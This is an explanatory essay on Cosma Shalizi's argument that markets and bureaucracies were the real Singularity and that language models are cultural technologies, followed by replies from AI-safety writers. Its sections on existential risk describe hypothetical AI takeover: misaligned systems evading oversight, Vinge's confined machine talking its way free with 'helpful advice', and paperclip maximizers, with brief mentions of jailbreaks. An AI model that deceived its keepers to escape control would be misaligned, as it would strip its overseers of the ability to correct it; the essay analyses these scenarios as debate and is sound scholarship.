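# Cosma Shalizi on AI existential risk, and the replies of AI-safety writers

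## Shalizi's claim that the Singularity has already happened

Cosma Shalizi is a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University who writes the blog Three-Toed Sloth. Since 2010 he has argued that the Singularity has already happened and was the Industrial Revolution. The term usually refers to a predicted moment when machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast and strange to foresee. He has since extended the argument to large language models (LLMs), the statistical models of text behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He groups LLMs with markets, bureaucracies and library catalogs, and he regards talk of their growing into a superintelligence as myth. A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Many writers on AI safety disagree with Shalizi and think that people may well build such a system, and that it would bring an existential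 risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Shalizi came to statistics from physics. According to Carnegie Mellon University's profile, *Cosma Shalizi*, he received his doctorate from Wisconsin-Madison in 2001, held research posts at the Santa Fe Institute and the University of Michigan, and joined Carnegie Mellon in 2005. On his home page, also titled *Cosma Shalizi*, he lists "collective cognition and distributed problem-solving" among his interests, and most of his writing on AI stems from that interest.

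Shalizi wrote some of this work alone, on his blog. He and the political scientist Henry Farrell wrote *Cognitive Democracy* (2012), which compares markets, hierarchies and democracies as ways of solving problems together. They also wrote *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023) for The Economist and *AI as Social Technology* (2026) for the Knight First Amendment Institute. With the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, they wrote *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), a paper in Science. Farrell has also developed the argument alone, and sometimes draws stronger conclusions from it.

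### Vinge's Singularity and the case for existential risk

The usual meaning of "Singularity" comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create an intelligence greater than their own. Once that happened, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The greater intelligence might come from computers that "wake up", from large computer networks together with their users, from very close links between people and computers, or from biology.

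He expected a runaway because of an argument that I. J. Good had made in the 1960s. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beats people at all intellectual work also beats them at designing machines. It can therefore design a better machine than itself, which can design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

The standard case for existential risk does not require an intelligence explosion. It has three steps: people build AI systems more capable than themselves, those systems have goals that differ from ours, and people permanently lose control of them. Experts now call such goals "misaligned", meaning that they conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society, according to the definition quoted in ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, a digest of the International AI Safety Report 2026. Inside Privacy's *International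 AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans among the abilities that would make a loss of control possible. Experts differ widely on how likely any of this is, and some call it implausible.

Vinge had already argued for the last step. He compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly and let the person pass them only a little information. Over years of the person's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge also thought that building rules into the machine would not help much, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it weaker than a rival's machine without them, and competition would favor the rival. He counted human extinction among the possible results.

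Farrell thinks both the fear and the hope now common in Silicon Valley go back to this paper. In *Vico's Singularity*, which he wrote alone for his newsletter Programmable Mutter, he calls the choice between machines that crush civilization and machines that carry it to the stars "Vinge's Fork". That explains why Shalizi addresses the Singularity itself and spends little time on particular disaster scenarios.

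### The 2010 checklist

*The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) is a very short post on Three-Toed Sloth, which Shalizi introduces as a "semi-crank pet notion". He asserts that the Singularity has happened, that we call it the industrial revolution or "the long nineteenth century", and that it was over by the end of 1918. He then lists six things people expect of a Singularity and writes "Check" after each one.

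Shalizi begins with technology that grows exponentially, but so unpredictably that even geniuses fail at long-range forecasts. He then describes a disorienting change in human life, including ecology, mentality and social organization. He offers no evidence for either, but the economic historian Brad DeLong, who endorsed the claim, supplied some for the second in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013). DeLong observed that before 1800, an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the start. Since then, farming, spinning, digging and smelting, which occupied nearly everyone who ever lived, have become the work of a small and shrinking minority.

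The third item is the end of the old constraints of space and time. The railway and the telegraph are the obvious candidates for what ended them, though Shalizi names neither. The fourth is an embrace of "the fusion of humanity and machines", which he also leaves unexplained. DeLong remarks that the remaining farmers, miners and factory workers are now mostly controllers of machines, which is a much more modest version of this fusion than Vinge had in mind.

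The argument depends on the last two items. One is the creation of vast, inhuman, distributed systems of information-processing, communication and control, by which Shalizi means the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy, public or private. He calls them "the coldest of all cold monsters", Nietzsche's phrase for the state. He says they treat people, including those whose minds and bodies make up the systems, like straw dogs, the ritual figures that worshippers in ancient China threw away after the ceremony. The other item is these networks' "implacable drive" to expand and to draw more and more of the world into themselves.

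Shalizi chose the word "drive" deliberately, rejecting "agenda" and "purpose" as too anthropomorphic. Shalizi says such words miss how strange these assemblages are: "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating." A market can spread into a village that never had one without anyone intending it. Traders look for customers, villagers look for cheaper cloth, and together their actions expand the market. Even a company has a purpose only in a loose sense. Two years later, Shalizi remarked that a firm is not a unified actor with coherent goals, and that getting it to behave like one is a feat of social engineering.

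### How a price or a category carries information

A market is an information processor in a fairly exact sense. The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that organizing an economy would be simple if someone held all the relevant information, but nobody does. In his example, retold in Marginal Revolution University's *Hayek on the Use of Knowledge in Society*, something disrupts the supply of tin, the price goes up, and buyers use less tin or find a substitute. They don't need to know what went wrong. The price leaves out everything about the disruption except what they can act on.

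Shalizi's longest piece on how much work this saves is *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay on *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet economists who hoped to plan an economy by computer. The planners must choose how much of each good to produce to get the most value out of limited resources. With *n* quantities to choose, the best algorithms Shalizi knew of needed a number of steps that grows roughly as *n* to the power 3.5. The Soviet economy of 1983 had some 12 million distinct products. A good solver could handle that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously allows it one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must track each good in each place. A thousand places means a thousand times as many variables and about 30 billion times as many steps, which increases the solving time from one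 second to roughly a thousand years.

Trading in pairs scales much better. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell in which the number of steps grows only as the square of *n*, so an economy a thousand times larger needs a million times as many steps. The resulting prices depend on who traded with whom first, and Shalizi recognizes that they can be unjust. Buyers can express their needs only as far as their money allows. At the extreme, he writes, the market starves people because feeding them is a less "efficient" use of food than giving rich people more.

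Bureaucracies also compress information, using categories where markets use prices. In their 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi call all such summaries coarse-grainings, which keep some features of something complex and discard the rest. They are lossy, so nobody can recover the original from the summary. One of the essay's examples, from the historian William Cronon, is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Standard grades let distant buyers purchase grain without inspecting it, which made a national market possible. The grades also let the owners of grain elevators mix just enough good grain into bad to reach the better grade, at the expense of farmers, who felt robbed and had trouble explaining how.

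Maoist China is a far worse case. Provincial statistics overstated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

Shalizi's 2012 essay ends by describing what it is like to live under such systems. He thinks Marx was right that the market is a human product, yet each of us meets it as "an autonomous and deeply alien force". But he thinks Marx missed that people experience every structure that emerges from their massed interactions this way. A bureaucracy can be just as cold and alien, and so can a thoroughly democratic state, even to its own citizens. Shalizi thinks we cannot get rid of these structures. He recommends finding the specific ways they hurt people and using the structures to check one another, which would mean more market in some places, less in others, and many failed experiments.

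### The shoggoth

In 2023, a cartoon prompted Shalizi and Farrell to bring LLMs into the argument. People in AI circles had begun drawing LLMs as shoggoths holding up a human mask with a smiley face attached. A shoggoth is a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, a shapeless mass of protoplasm that alien masters bred as a slave and that later rebelled. In *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), his extended version of the argument, Farrell explains that the mask represents the extra training that makes a raw model sound like a person, and the smiley represents further training that discourages offensive or dangerous output. When a test version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced text about wanting to be "free" and "alive", a friend in the industry congratulated the journalist chatting with it on "glimpsing the shoggoth".

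Farrell and Shalizi accept the image of an LLM as a masked shoggoth but change what the shoggoth is. In a passage reprinted in Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, they write that "we've lived among shoggoths for centuries", and they count the market system, bureaucracy and even electoral democracy among them. Behind an LLM's mask, on their account, is an immense quantity of human writing, boiled down. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), his own note on the essay, Shalizi calls LLMs "recent and still-minor members" of this older family, but adds that they take in the products of human minds, while markets and states actually run on human beings.

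Farrell, on his own, goes further. Once you understand this properly, he writes, "you stop worrying about the Singularity."

Shalizi's dating of the Singularity has changed. In 2010 he wrote that it was over by 1918. In The Economist it "began" at least two centuries ago, and by 2026 Farrell and Shalizi were describing AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that is still going on. The later version fits the history better. DeLong reckoned in 2013 that only 5% of people lived in countries with an income per head above $40,000 a year, and he expected the rise in incomes to last through this century and the next. The starting date is also uncertain. Readers at Language Log asked why religions, or Hobbes's *Leviathan* of 1651, should not count, and Farrell and Shalizi themselves call bureaucracy "ancient". Such systems mostly gained reach in the nineteenth century. But if the Singularity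 is still under way, as in the later version, its early start is no reason to think the strangest part is behind us.

### The item missing from the list

None of the six items is a machine more intelligent than a person, which Vinge considered essential to the Singularity. He had more or less anticipated Shalizi's objection. He quotes a recollection of the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s spoke of accelerating technology and changing ways of life as approaching "some essential singularity" in history. Vinge comments that von Neumann was apparently still thinking of normal progress, whereas for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Shalizi's checklist fits von Neumann's idea very well but not Vinge's, and Shalizi largely concedes this when he remarks that markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent as we experience intelligence.

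Shalizi could argue that markets are superhuman because they get around the planning problem. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (2025), he writes that markets, bureaucracies, democracies and scientific disciplines accomplish feats beyond any individual mind. Vinge's list of routes to superhuman intelligence also includes networks together with their users, so Vinge had no objection to one partly made of people. But a price system is very good at one kind of problem, and it cannot design a better price system. Industrial machines in the nineteenth century did make better machines, but people drew the plans, so the product never took over the designing, which is the step that drives Good's explosion.

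In a footnote to the same 2025 post, Shalizi also complains that people who talk about the Singularity treat "this function increases" as if it meant "this function goes to infinity", or even that it gets there in finite time. He is right about the mathematics. A quantity can rise forever and stay under a ceiling, as 1 − 1/*t* does, and even exponential growth is finite at every date. This is a good objection to forecasts that extrapolate a curve to infinity. But it doesn't refute the first step of the argument for AI risk, since machine ability could level off well above ours.

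So the checklist gives no reason to think that nobody will build a superintelligence. In 2026, Farrell and Shalizi said they were not trying to test accounts centered on human-level AI, though they dismissed the arrival of such machines as "a pious (or blasphemous) hope, not a rational forecast."

The 2010 argument supports a narrower claim, that rapid, bewildering, unforeseeable change is poor evidence that a superhuman mind is at work or on its way, because the nineteenth century had all of that without one. More awkwardly for Shalizi's side, it also implies that proving an LLM has no purposes would not prove it safe. On his account, systems with no purpose and no intelligence in the ordinary sense have escaped the control of the people who make them up, and the Chinese famine shows how many people such a system can kill. The remedy he proposed in 2012, playing these powers off against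 each other, was meant for systems that depend on people, who can withhold their work, money or votes. In 2023 a Language Log reader signing as Seth pointed out that markets and bureaucracies would end if humanity did, but the AI that people fear would not.

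## Why he sees language models as cultural and social technology

Shalizi groups LLMs with library catalogs and markets because of how they work, which he describes in statistical terms. An LLM is a probability model of text, and its makers fit it by maximum likelihood, a method from the early twentieth century. In his April 2025 post on Three-Toed Sloth, he concludes from this that LLMs are a cultural technology, that they are a social technology, and that they are not agents and do not reason or plan. An agent is a system that chooses actions to reach goals. The statistics support the first two conclusions quite well, but they don't fully establish that LLMs are not agents.

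### How a probability model writes a job letter

Suppose the phrase "I am writing to" appears in 100 old job-application letters, followed by "apply" in 60, "express" in 30 and "inquire" in 10. Maximum likelihood means choosing the probabilities that make the text people wrote as probable as possible. Here those are the proportions in the letters, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Giving each word a probability of one third would make the same 100 words about 500 million times less likely.

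A prompt acts as a condition on the model's probabilities. Once a user has typed "I am writing to", only the probabilities of text that follows these words matter. The program picks the next word by a weighted random draw, which produces "apply" six times out of ten. It adds the word to the text and draws again until the letter is complete. None of this alters the model. In the outline of his fall 2025 course at Carnegie Mellon, Shalizi explains that a prompt can make a model produce otherwise improbable text without changing the underlying probabilities. He says the same of "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety training.

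Counting fails for most prompts because they are new. If "As a lighthouse keeper, I have" never appears in the collection, the count is zero out of zero. Smoothing instead estimates the next word from similar contexts. Suppose that "maintained" follows "As a night watchman, I have" 70% of the time and "As a museum guide, I have" 10% of the time. If the watchman's sentence counts as three times as similar to the lighthouse keeper's, it gets three times the weight, and the probability of "maintained" is (3 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.55. This estimate loses anything peculiar to lighthouses, which is part of what Shalizi means when he calls these models lossy.

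Real LLMs have no collection of letters to look things up in. In his online notebook, *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), Shalizi puts their size at roughly a billion to a hundred billion numbers, far too few to store the training text. The program cuts the prompt into tokens, which are short chunks of characters, and represents each token as a list of numbers, *x*. It then replaces each token's list with a weighted average of that list and those of earlier tokens. If *K* measures similarity, the new list for token *t* is

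Σ *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ₜ) *x*ᵢ ÷ Σ *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ₜ),

where both sums run over the tokens up to and including *t*. This is the lighthouse arithmetic again, applied to the words of the prompt. A small neural network transforms the averages, the two steps repeat many times, and the final result is a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts all the numbers involved, including those that determine which tokens count as similar.

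Engineers call the averaging step "attention". Shalizi finds the name misleading because human attention is selective, while this step gives some weight to everything. He regards it as kernel smoothing, which E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson proposed independently in 1964. He doesn't think this makes the results less impressive, and notes that people had worked with such methods for decades without coming anywhere near what LLMs can do.

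### A pass to the House of Intellect

All technologies pass from person to person, but Shalizi reserves the term "cultural technology" for those that change how this transmission happens, such as writing, printing and sound recording. He credits Gopnik with the idea that LLMs are cultural technologies, and calls it "Gopnikism". A library's card catalog helped readers find other people's work. In the notebook, he writes that prompting an LLM is something like searching a library for passages close to the prompt and sampling from what follows them.

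This view explains the joke in the title of his 2025 post. To Shalizi, worrying that LLMs will grow into uncontrollable artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks) is "as if I'd had nightmares about card catalogs going feral."

The joke is funny because a catalog can't do anything. A reader uses a card to find a book, whereas an LLM writes new text, including computer code that other machines can run. Shalizi knows the comparison is loose. He says "something like" a search because the model generates text it has never stored, and he remarks that a more constructive person would work out where the analogy fails. Until someone does, the analogy is a poor guide to what an LLM can do, though it explains well where an LLM's material comes from.

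Shalizi thinks LLMs supply what the historian Jacques Barzun called intellect. In *The House of Intellect* (1959), Barzun distinguished intelligence, which belongs to one person and dies with that person, from intellect, which is intelligence that a society has stored in shared habits, signs and rules. His example is the alphabet. Inventing it took a series of intelligent acts, but millions of people who could never have invented it learn it easily. LLMs reproduce the formulas and conventions of nearly every kind of writing, and much of intellectual life consists of formulas. Scientific papers, for example, all follow much the same plan because readers want to find the reagents or the algorithm quickly.

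Shalizi expanded this into a talk at a New York University workshop in March 2026. In his slides, *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), he concludes that generative AI is "mechanized/prosthetic tradition". According to the fuller text that DeLong (2026) reprinted, he told the audience to expect an all-access pass to the House of Intellect rather than "geniuses in a data-center". The pass covers only what is online, which leaves out unwritten languages, secretive traditions and anything really new. DeLong adds his own view that the real superintelligence is five thousand years of accumulated writing, and that LLMs are a front end to it.

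The computer scientist Ben Recht, who attended the workshop, preferred "mechanized tradition" to any earlier version of the idea. In *Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Recht (2026) highlights a sentence from the talk: "Following a tradition means not having to think for oneself." Both men mean this partly as praise, since nobody has time to think everything through from scratch.

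Recht's example is an experiment that Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin presented at the workshop. They used *Exercices de Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one dull story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They asked 186 people to compare passages from the English translation with AI versions in the same styles. Without labels, people chose the AI version 55% of the time. With correct labels, they chose it 48% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, people chose the AI version, now labeled as human, 62% of the time. So an LLM can follow a recipe for style about as well as a master, at least to the taste of online volunteers, though the idea of telling the story 99 ways was Queneau's.

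### The people behind the answer

Shalizi also considers LLMs a social technology, because they create a relation between the user and the people who wrote the training text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job letter is dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants. Someone who asks how to clean up a data file is dealing with the programmers who used to answer questions on the website Stack Overflow. In his March slides Shalizi enjoys making this sound like Marx, saying that users think they are talking to an artificial intelligence when they are really in a social relation with the people who wrote the sources.

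Statisticians can measure that relation. An influence function estimates how much a fitted model would change if you removed one item from the data, and in 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues made the calculation work for LLMs. Someone with access to the model and its training text can rank the documents that contributed most to an answer. One example Shalizi shows traces back to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*.

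This is good evidence that LLMs depend on other people's writing, which matters for arguments about who should be paid for that writing. It's weaker evidence that LLMs have no mind, because a person's answers would also change if you could delete a book from their past.

### Agents, reasoning and planning

Shalizi writes that LLMs have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and not even goals in the sense that a thermostat has one. In his view, telling a chatbot to be an agent only produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent, and any appearance of reasoning or planning is a by-product of next-word prediction.

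Shalizi is more careful when he writes with others. In their 2025 Science paper, Farrell and colleagues, Shalizi among them, say intelligent agents can perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and devise new goals. They argue that "scaling" (giving current designs more data and computing power) will not turn LLMs into agents, because LLMs only sample and generate text and images and have no conception of truth. An LLM writing a job letter, for example, may credit the applicant with five years' experience simply because such letters usually do. But they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have an agent's abilities one day, and they point out that "Human brains do, after all." They thought that the systems attempting this, in robotics for example, were still very far from succeeding.

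So they reject one way of building an artificial agent but leave open whether another could work. They argue against it by inferring what a model will never do from how people fit it, and Shalizi's own writing gives several reasons to distrust that inference.

One is a theorem that he and James Crutchfield proved in 2001. If a predictor gets the probabilities of the next symbol right, and can update its state from each new symbol, then it also gets the probabilities right as far ahead as you like. In the notebook, he therefore calls predicting the next symbol "actually a very powerful goal". For example, working out a proof helps in predicting its last line well. The smallest predictor of this kind would also reveal a lot about the process that produced the symbols. He leaves open whether LLMs contain anything like it, calling this "a fascinating and important question".

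In the 2025 post, Shalizi also tells a story about Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In January 1956 they had written a program to prove theorems in logic, but their computer was on back order, so they ran the program on people. Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students each took a card with one part of the program and carried out that part when called. The group proved its theorems. Shalizi uses the story to show how hard it can be to tell a social organization from an information-processing system. It also shows that a system can prove theorems even if each part only follows simple instructions. If so, knowing that each step in an LLM is a weighted average or some similarly simple operation doesn't settle whether the model as a whole reasons.

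Shalizi has a mathematical result about what LLMs can't do. They use only a fixed length of preceding text, the context window, so they cannot represent some patterns exactly. His favorite example is a source that repeatedly tosses a coin to decide whether to emit a single 0 or a pair of 1s. Predicting it perfectly requires remembering whether the current run of 1s is odd or even so far, and an LLM loses that information once the run fills the window. The proof holds for a window of any size, but the chance that a run fills a window of 1,000 symbols is below 1 in 10¹⁵⁰. Shalizi says he has "no idea" what the result implies in practice.

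He has also retreated once from an argument of this type. In 2023 he thought that people who believed they had gotten chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions were fooling themselves, partly because an LLM had no way to refer from one part of its input to another. Readers objected, and in January 2024 he conceded that he might have underestimated what attention can do. He still insists, reasonably, that chatbots are very good at making up instructions that never existed.

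The biggest gap in the argument from maximum likelihood is the extra training that follows the fitting, which Shalizi discusses in a footnote to the 2025 post. Typically, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Shalizi notes that this deliberately moves the model away from the probabilities in the original text, and he thinks the possibilities are "huge". A model that developers have rewarded for getting results is no longer just a summary of what people wrote, so the argument applies much less to it.

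### What a summary discards, and who pays

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi treat LLMs as coarse-grainings, like prices and official categories. They ask what information each one discards and who gains or loses as a result. The mixing of grain in Chicago's elevators shows how the two are connected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the top grade allows 2% dirt. An elevator owner buys one bushel with 1% dirt for a dollar and another with 3% for 80 cents, then mixes them into two bushels with 2% dirt and sells them for two dollars. Because the grade records only whether a bushel is within the limit, the farmer with the cleaner grain gets nothing extra for it, and the owner keeps 20 cents.

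Whether an LLM loses something depends largely on how common it is, because training optimizes average performance. Suppose a change to a model gains 1 point on each of 990 common cases and loses 50 points on each of 10 rare ones. The gains total 990 points and the losses 500, so the average over all 1,000 cases rises by 0.49. Training will favor the change, and anyone who checks only the average will see an improvement.

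Developers can counter this by giving rare cases extra weight. Counting each one twice would reverse the result, with 1,000 points lost against 990 gained. A bigger model may also improve on both kinds of case, which would make the trade unnecessary. But developers can only give extra weight to rare cases they know about, which excludes any case that is new to everyone.

The handling of unusual cases matters a great deal in government. Farrell and Shalizi cite Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein's observation that an official can use an unusual case to rethink a policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it already has, sometimes with unwarranted confidence. They also draw on Daniel Berliner's work on public comments. Language models are good at sorting thousands of comments into themes but bad at spotting the one that reports a problem nobody had thought of, which may be the most valuable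 comment.

The Chicago farmers could at least read the grading rules, but the categories inside an LLM are often obscure even to specialists, so people harmed by those categories may have trouble explaining how. Farrell and Shalizi also expect benefits, such as translation between the jargons of different armed services, which cause enough confusion that the Pentagon runs a terminology program. Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies using LLMs will be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics suppose.

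### The harms he takes seriously

Shalizi thinks LLMs can do harm. In the March talk he called mechanized tradition "incredible, and perhaps a disaster". He worries that people will get the outward forms of a tradition without the habits of mind that used to come with learning it. For this reason, he lets students in his generative AI course use AI only if they hand in a transcript, and he tells them that using it for the parts that require thinking is "actively harmful" to their learning.

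He also worries about who gets paid for original work, and that LLMs may serve people with unusual ideas badly. He and his Science co-authors add the displacement of office workers, a possible flattening of culture, and the power of the few companies that own the models. Writers and distributors need each other, but each profits when the other's work costs less, and concentrated ownership gives the owners an advantage. They point out that earlier technologies became tolerable through institutions that people fought for, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, and they want similar efforts now.

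In the 2025 post, Shalizi says that every social technology has its own ways of going horribly wrong, and that we have no idea yet what those are for large models. This is sensible, but it fits poorly with his certainty that one particular way of going wrong is a myth.

He objects to talk of superintelligence because it draws attention from all this. He sees it as the latest version of very old hopes and fears about the end of the world, and in the notebook he calls its believers "maniacal cultists" whom he can't take seriously enough to refute. Those old hopes and fears may explain why some people find the idea attractive, but they don't show that those people are wrong.

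The 2026 essay makes a better argument, that belief in imminent AGI is already doing damage. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, one of the two authors asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal bureaucracy, whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. But this person was counting on AGI to do the experts' work, and someone who expected AGI just as soon but feared it would have good reason to keep the experts.

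## How AI-safety writers answer the comparison with markets and bureaucracies

No AI-safety writer seems to have published a substantial reply to Shalizi or to his joint papers. But the comparison is common, and people in the field have answered it several times when others made it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, was answering the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. Most of the other replies address the general claim that corporations are already superintelligences. They therefore deal with corporations, which have bosses and some sort of aim, while Shalizi writes mainly about markets and bureaucracies and denies that these have purposes. Some of the replies apply to his version better than others.

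The people who respond to Shalizi's joint work by name come from outside AI safety. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* opens with his and Farrell's point that the Singularity story is decades older than LLMs. William Cullerne Bown objected that LLMs are a cultural technology but not a social one, because a market produces a single number and an election produces a winner, while an LLM produces neither. Farrell replied that bureaucratic categories, like LLMs, serve many different tasks. Their disagreement is about classification and has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

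### Alexander's reply to Chiang

Chiang argued in BuzzFeed that the superintelligence people fear, which pursues one goal and ignores everything else we value, is really a portrait of capitalism. He thought technology billionaires imagine a machine that will stop at nothing because they run their companies that way. Alexander replied in 2018, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted the likeness and called both "non-human optimizers". His example was Facebook, which "knows" that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, since it consists of people who know this, but has no incentive to act on it. Alexander expects a superintelligence to be in a similar position.

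He rejected only the conclusion. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, and someone might therefore call stars the real fusion plants. But the resemblance is no reason to think that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant. If anything, stars show that fusion is possible.

Alexander also disliked the diagnosis of projection. He has seen amateur therapists decide that a patient must unconsciously hate her children because she says her husband does, and then discover that the husband was abusing them. He added that the theory of AI risk started with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, not with billionaires, and that Silicon Valley took it up later.

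Several of his readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was warning about capitalism and his warning didn't depend on AI being harmless. Others complained that the post gave no reason to expect a dangerous AI. Both complaints seem fair, because the fusion example refutes one bad argument but leaves open whether anyone can build a fusion plant.

Alexander's fusion example is a weaker objection to Shalizi than to Chiang, because Shalizi's denial also rests on his view that LLMs have no goals and do not plan. In the example's terms, he has inspected the machine that people call a fusion plant and reported that it is something else. If he is right, those who fear superintelligence have to say what else would produce it. They could consistently accept everything he writes about LLMs, conclude that LLMs are not the dangerous kind of AI, and still worry about whatever comes next.

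Alexander's complaint about projection applies more strongly to Shalizi. In a footnote on Three-Toed Sloth, Shalizi recalls an old joke in which people ask a supercomputer whether there is a god and it answers, "There is now." People have told the joke since the 1950s, when computers could do very little, and he takes this as a sign that part of us wants to make myths about these machines. His diagnosis is much like Chiang's.

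### Does the argument for AI risk prove too much?

Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, made stronger use of the comparison in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where she applied the usual argument for existential risk to corporations instead of AI systems. In her version, corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals humanity would want, and a powerful system with slightly wrong goals is supposed to be disastrous. Corporations can also do far more than any individual, so they should gradually gather power until they control the future. Yet hardly anyone expects corporations to exterminate us, so she concludes that the argument must be wrong or incomplete.

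Unlike Chiang's version, this one is not an argument that superintelligence will never come, so the fusion example does not rebut it. Grace also anticipated the obvious answers: corporations consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent, and they may not be smart or coherent enough to take over. She replied that the argument for AI risk then has to include these points, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. She still considered existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

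Much of what she asked for appears in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. The article grants that a corporation far outperforms any individual on work that people can divide up. Boeing designs a much better airliner than its best engineer could alone. But if Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a large crowd who chose their moves together over the internet.

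Corporations are also bad at improving their own thinking. Few have even set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on outcomes, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. No corporation can redesign its employees' brains. An AI might be able to rewrite its own algorithms, and might think much faster than a person. Suppose one AI project is two months ahead of its nearest rival when its system begins to think a thousand times faster than a person. The system could do more than 160 years' worth of human thinking in those two months. A corporation can't get the same advantage by hiring more people, because each of them still thinks at the ordinary speed.

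Corporations are also restrained by rivals, governments and trading partners of similar ability, and a chief executive who breaks the law can go to prison. A standard thought experiment imagines a "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even tobacco companies consist of people who would object to being turned into paperclips, but such a machine would have no qualms. Its copies might also cooperate perfectly, which the directors of a company seldom do.

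According to Arbital, these differences rule out the inference that superintelligences would be no more dangerous than corporations. That seems right, but the differences describe a machine that might exist and are no reason to expect one. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi say that stories about paperclip maximizers are "not nearly weird enough", because real futures will be messier. They also point out that LLMs are not optimizers, although an optimizer adjusts their parameters in training. They cite work by Alexander Hägele and colleagues suggesting that models become less coherent as they reason for longer.

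Grace had similar doubts. She called a system a "pseudo-agent" if it pushes toward a goal without seizing every means of reaching it. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw, and she thought buyers of AI might have the same preference. Her idea of a pseudo-agent is close to Shalizi's 2010 description of markets as having a "drive" but no purpose.

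These doubts weaken the argument that an AI would be a single-minded maximizer, but do much less to weaken the points about speed and copying, which apply to software whether or not it has goals.

Human members also restrain a boardroom more effectively than they restrain a market. If grain dealers sell to the highest bidder, the poor can starve without anyone in the market deciding that they should.

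### How much better is a thousand people's best idea?

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, tried to estimate how much better a group can do than its members. He was answering people who call corporations misaligned superintelligences. In his model, each person proposes one idea, and the group keeps the best one. The quality of the ideas follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

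With two people, the ideas differ by about 22.6 points on average. The better one is half of that above the mean, so its expected quality is about 111. For a group of *n* people, the expected quality of the best idea is 100 + 20*m*, where *m* is the expected largest value among *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This gives:

| People | Expected quality of the best idea |
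|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 7 billion | 228 |

Miles's figures in the video are lower, about 135 for a thousand people, and don't follow from the spread he states. The gains still shrink as people are added, since the first hundred add 50 points and the next nine hundred add only 15. The expected result for a thousand people is still impressive by ordinary standards, because one person alone would match it only about once in 1,700 tries.

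Miles thought even this was too generous. The model assumes the ideas are independent, but colleagues have usually read the same books and tend to make the same mistakes. If the whole group shares half the variance in quality, the expected best of a hundred ideas falls from 150 to about 135. The group also has to recognize its best idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that an expert commentator took for a mistake. A committee of strong players would almost certainly have rejected it.

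AISafety.info, a site for general readers, gives a shorter version of the argument, based on distinctions from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A corporation comes closest to collective superintelligence, in which many minds divide up a task, but it lacks superhuman speed and superhuman quality of thought. No number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. Einstein invented general relativity, but on this account ten thousand average physicists probably would not have.

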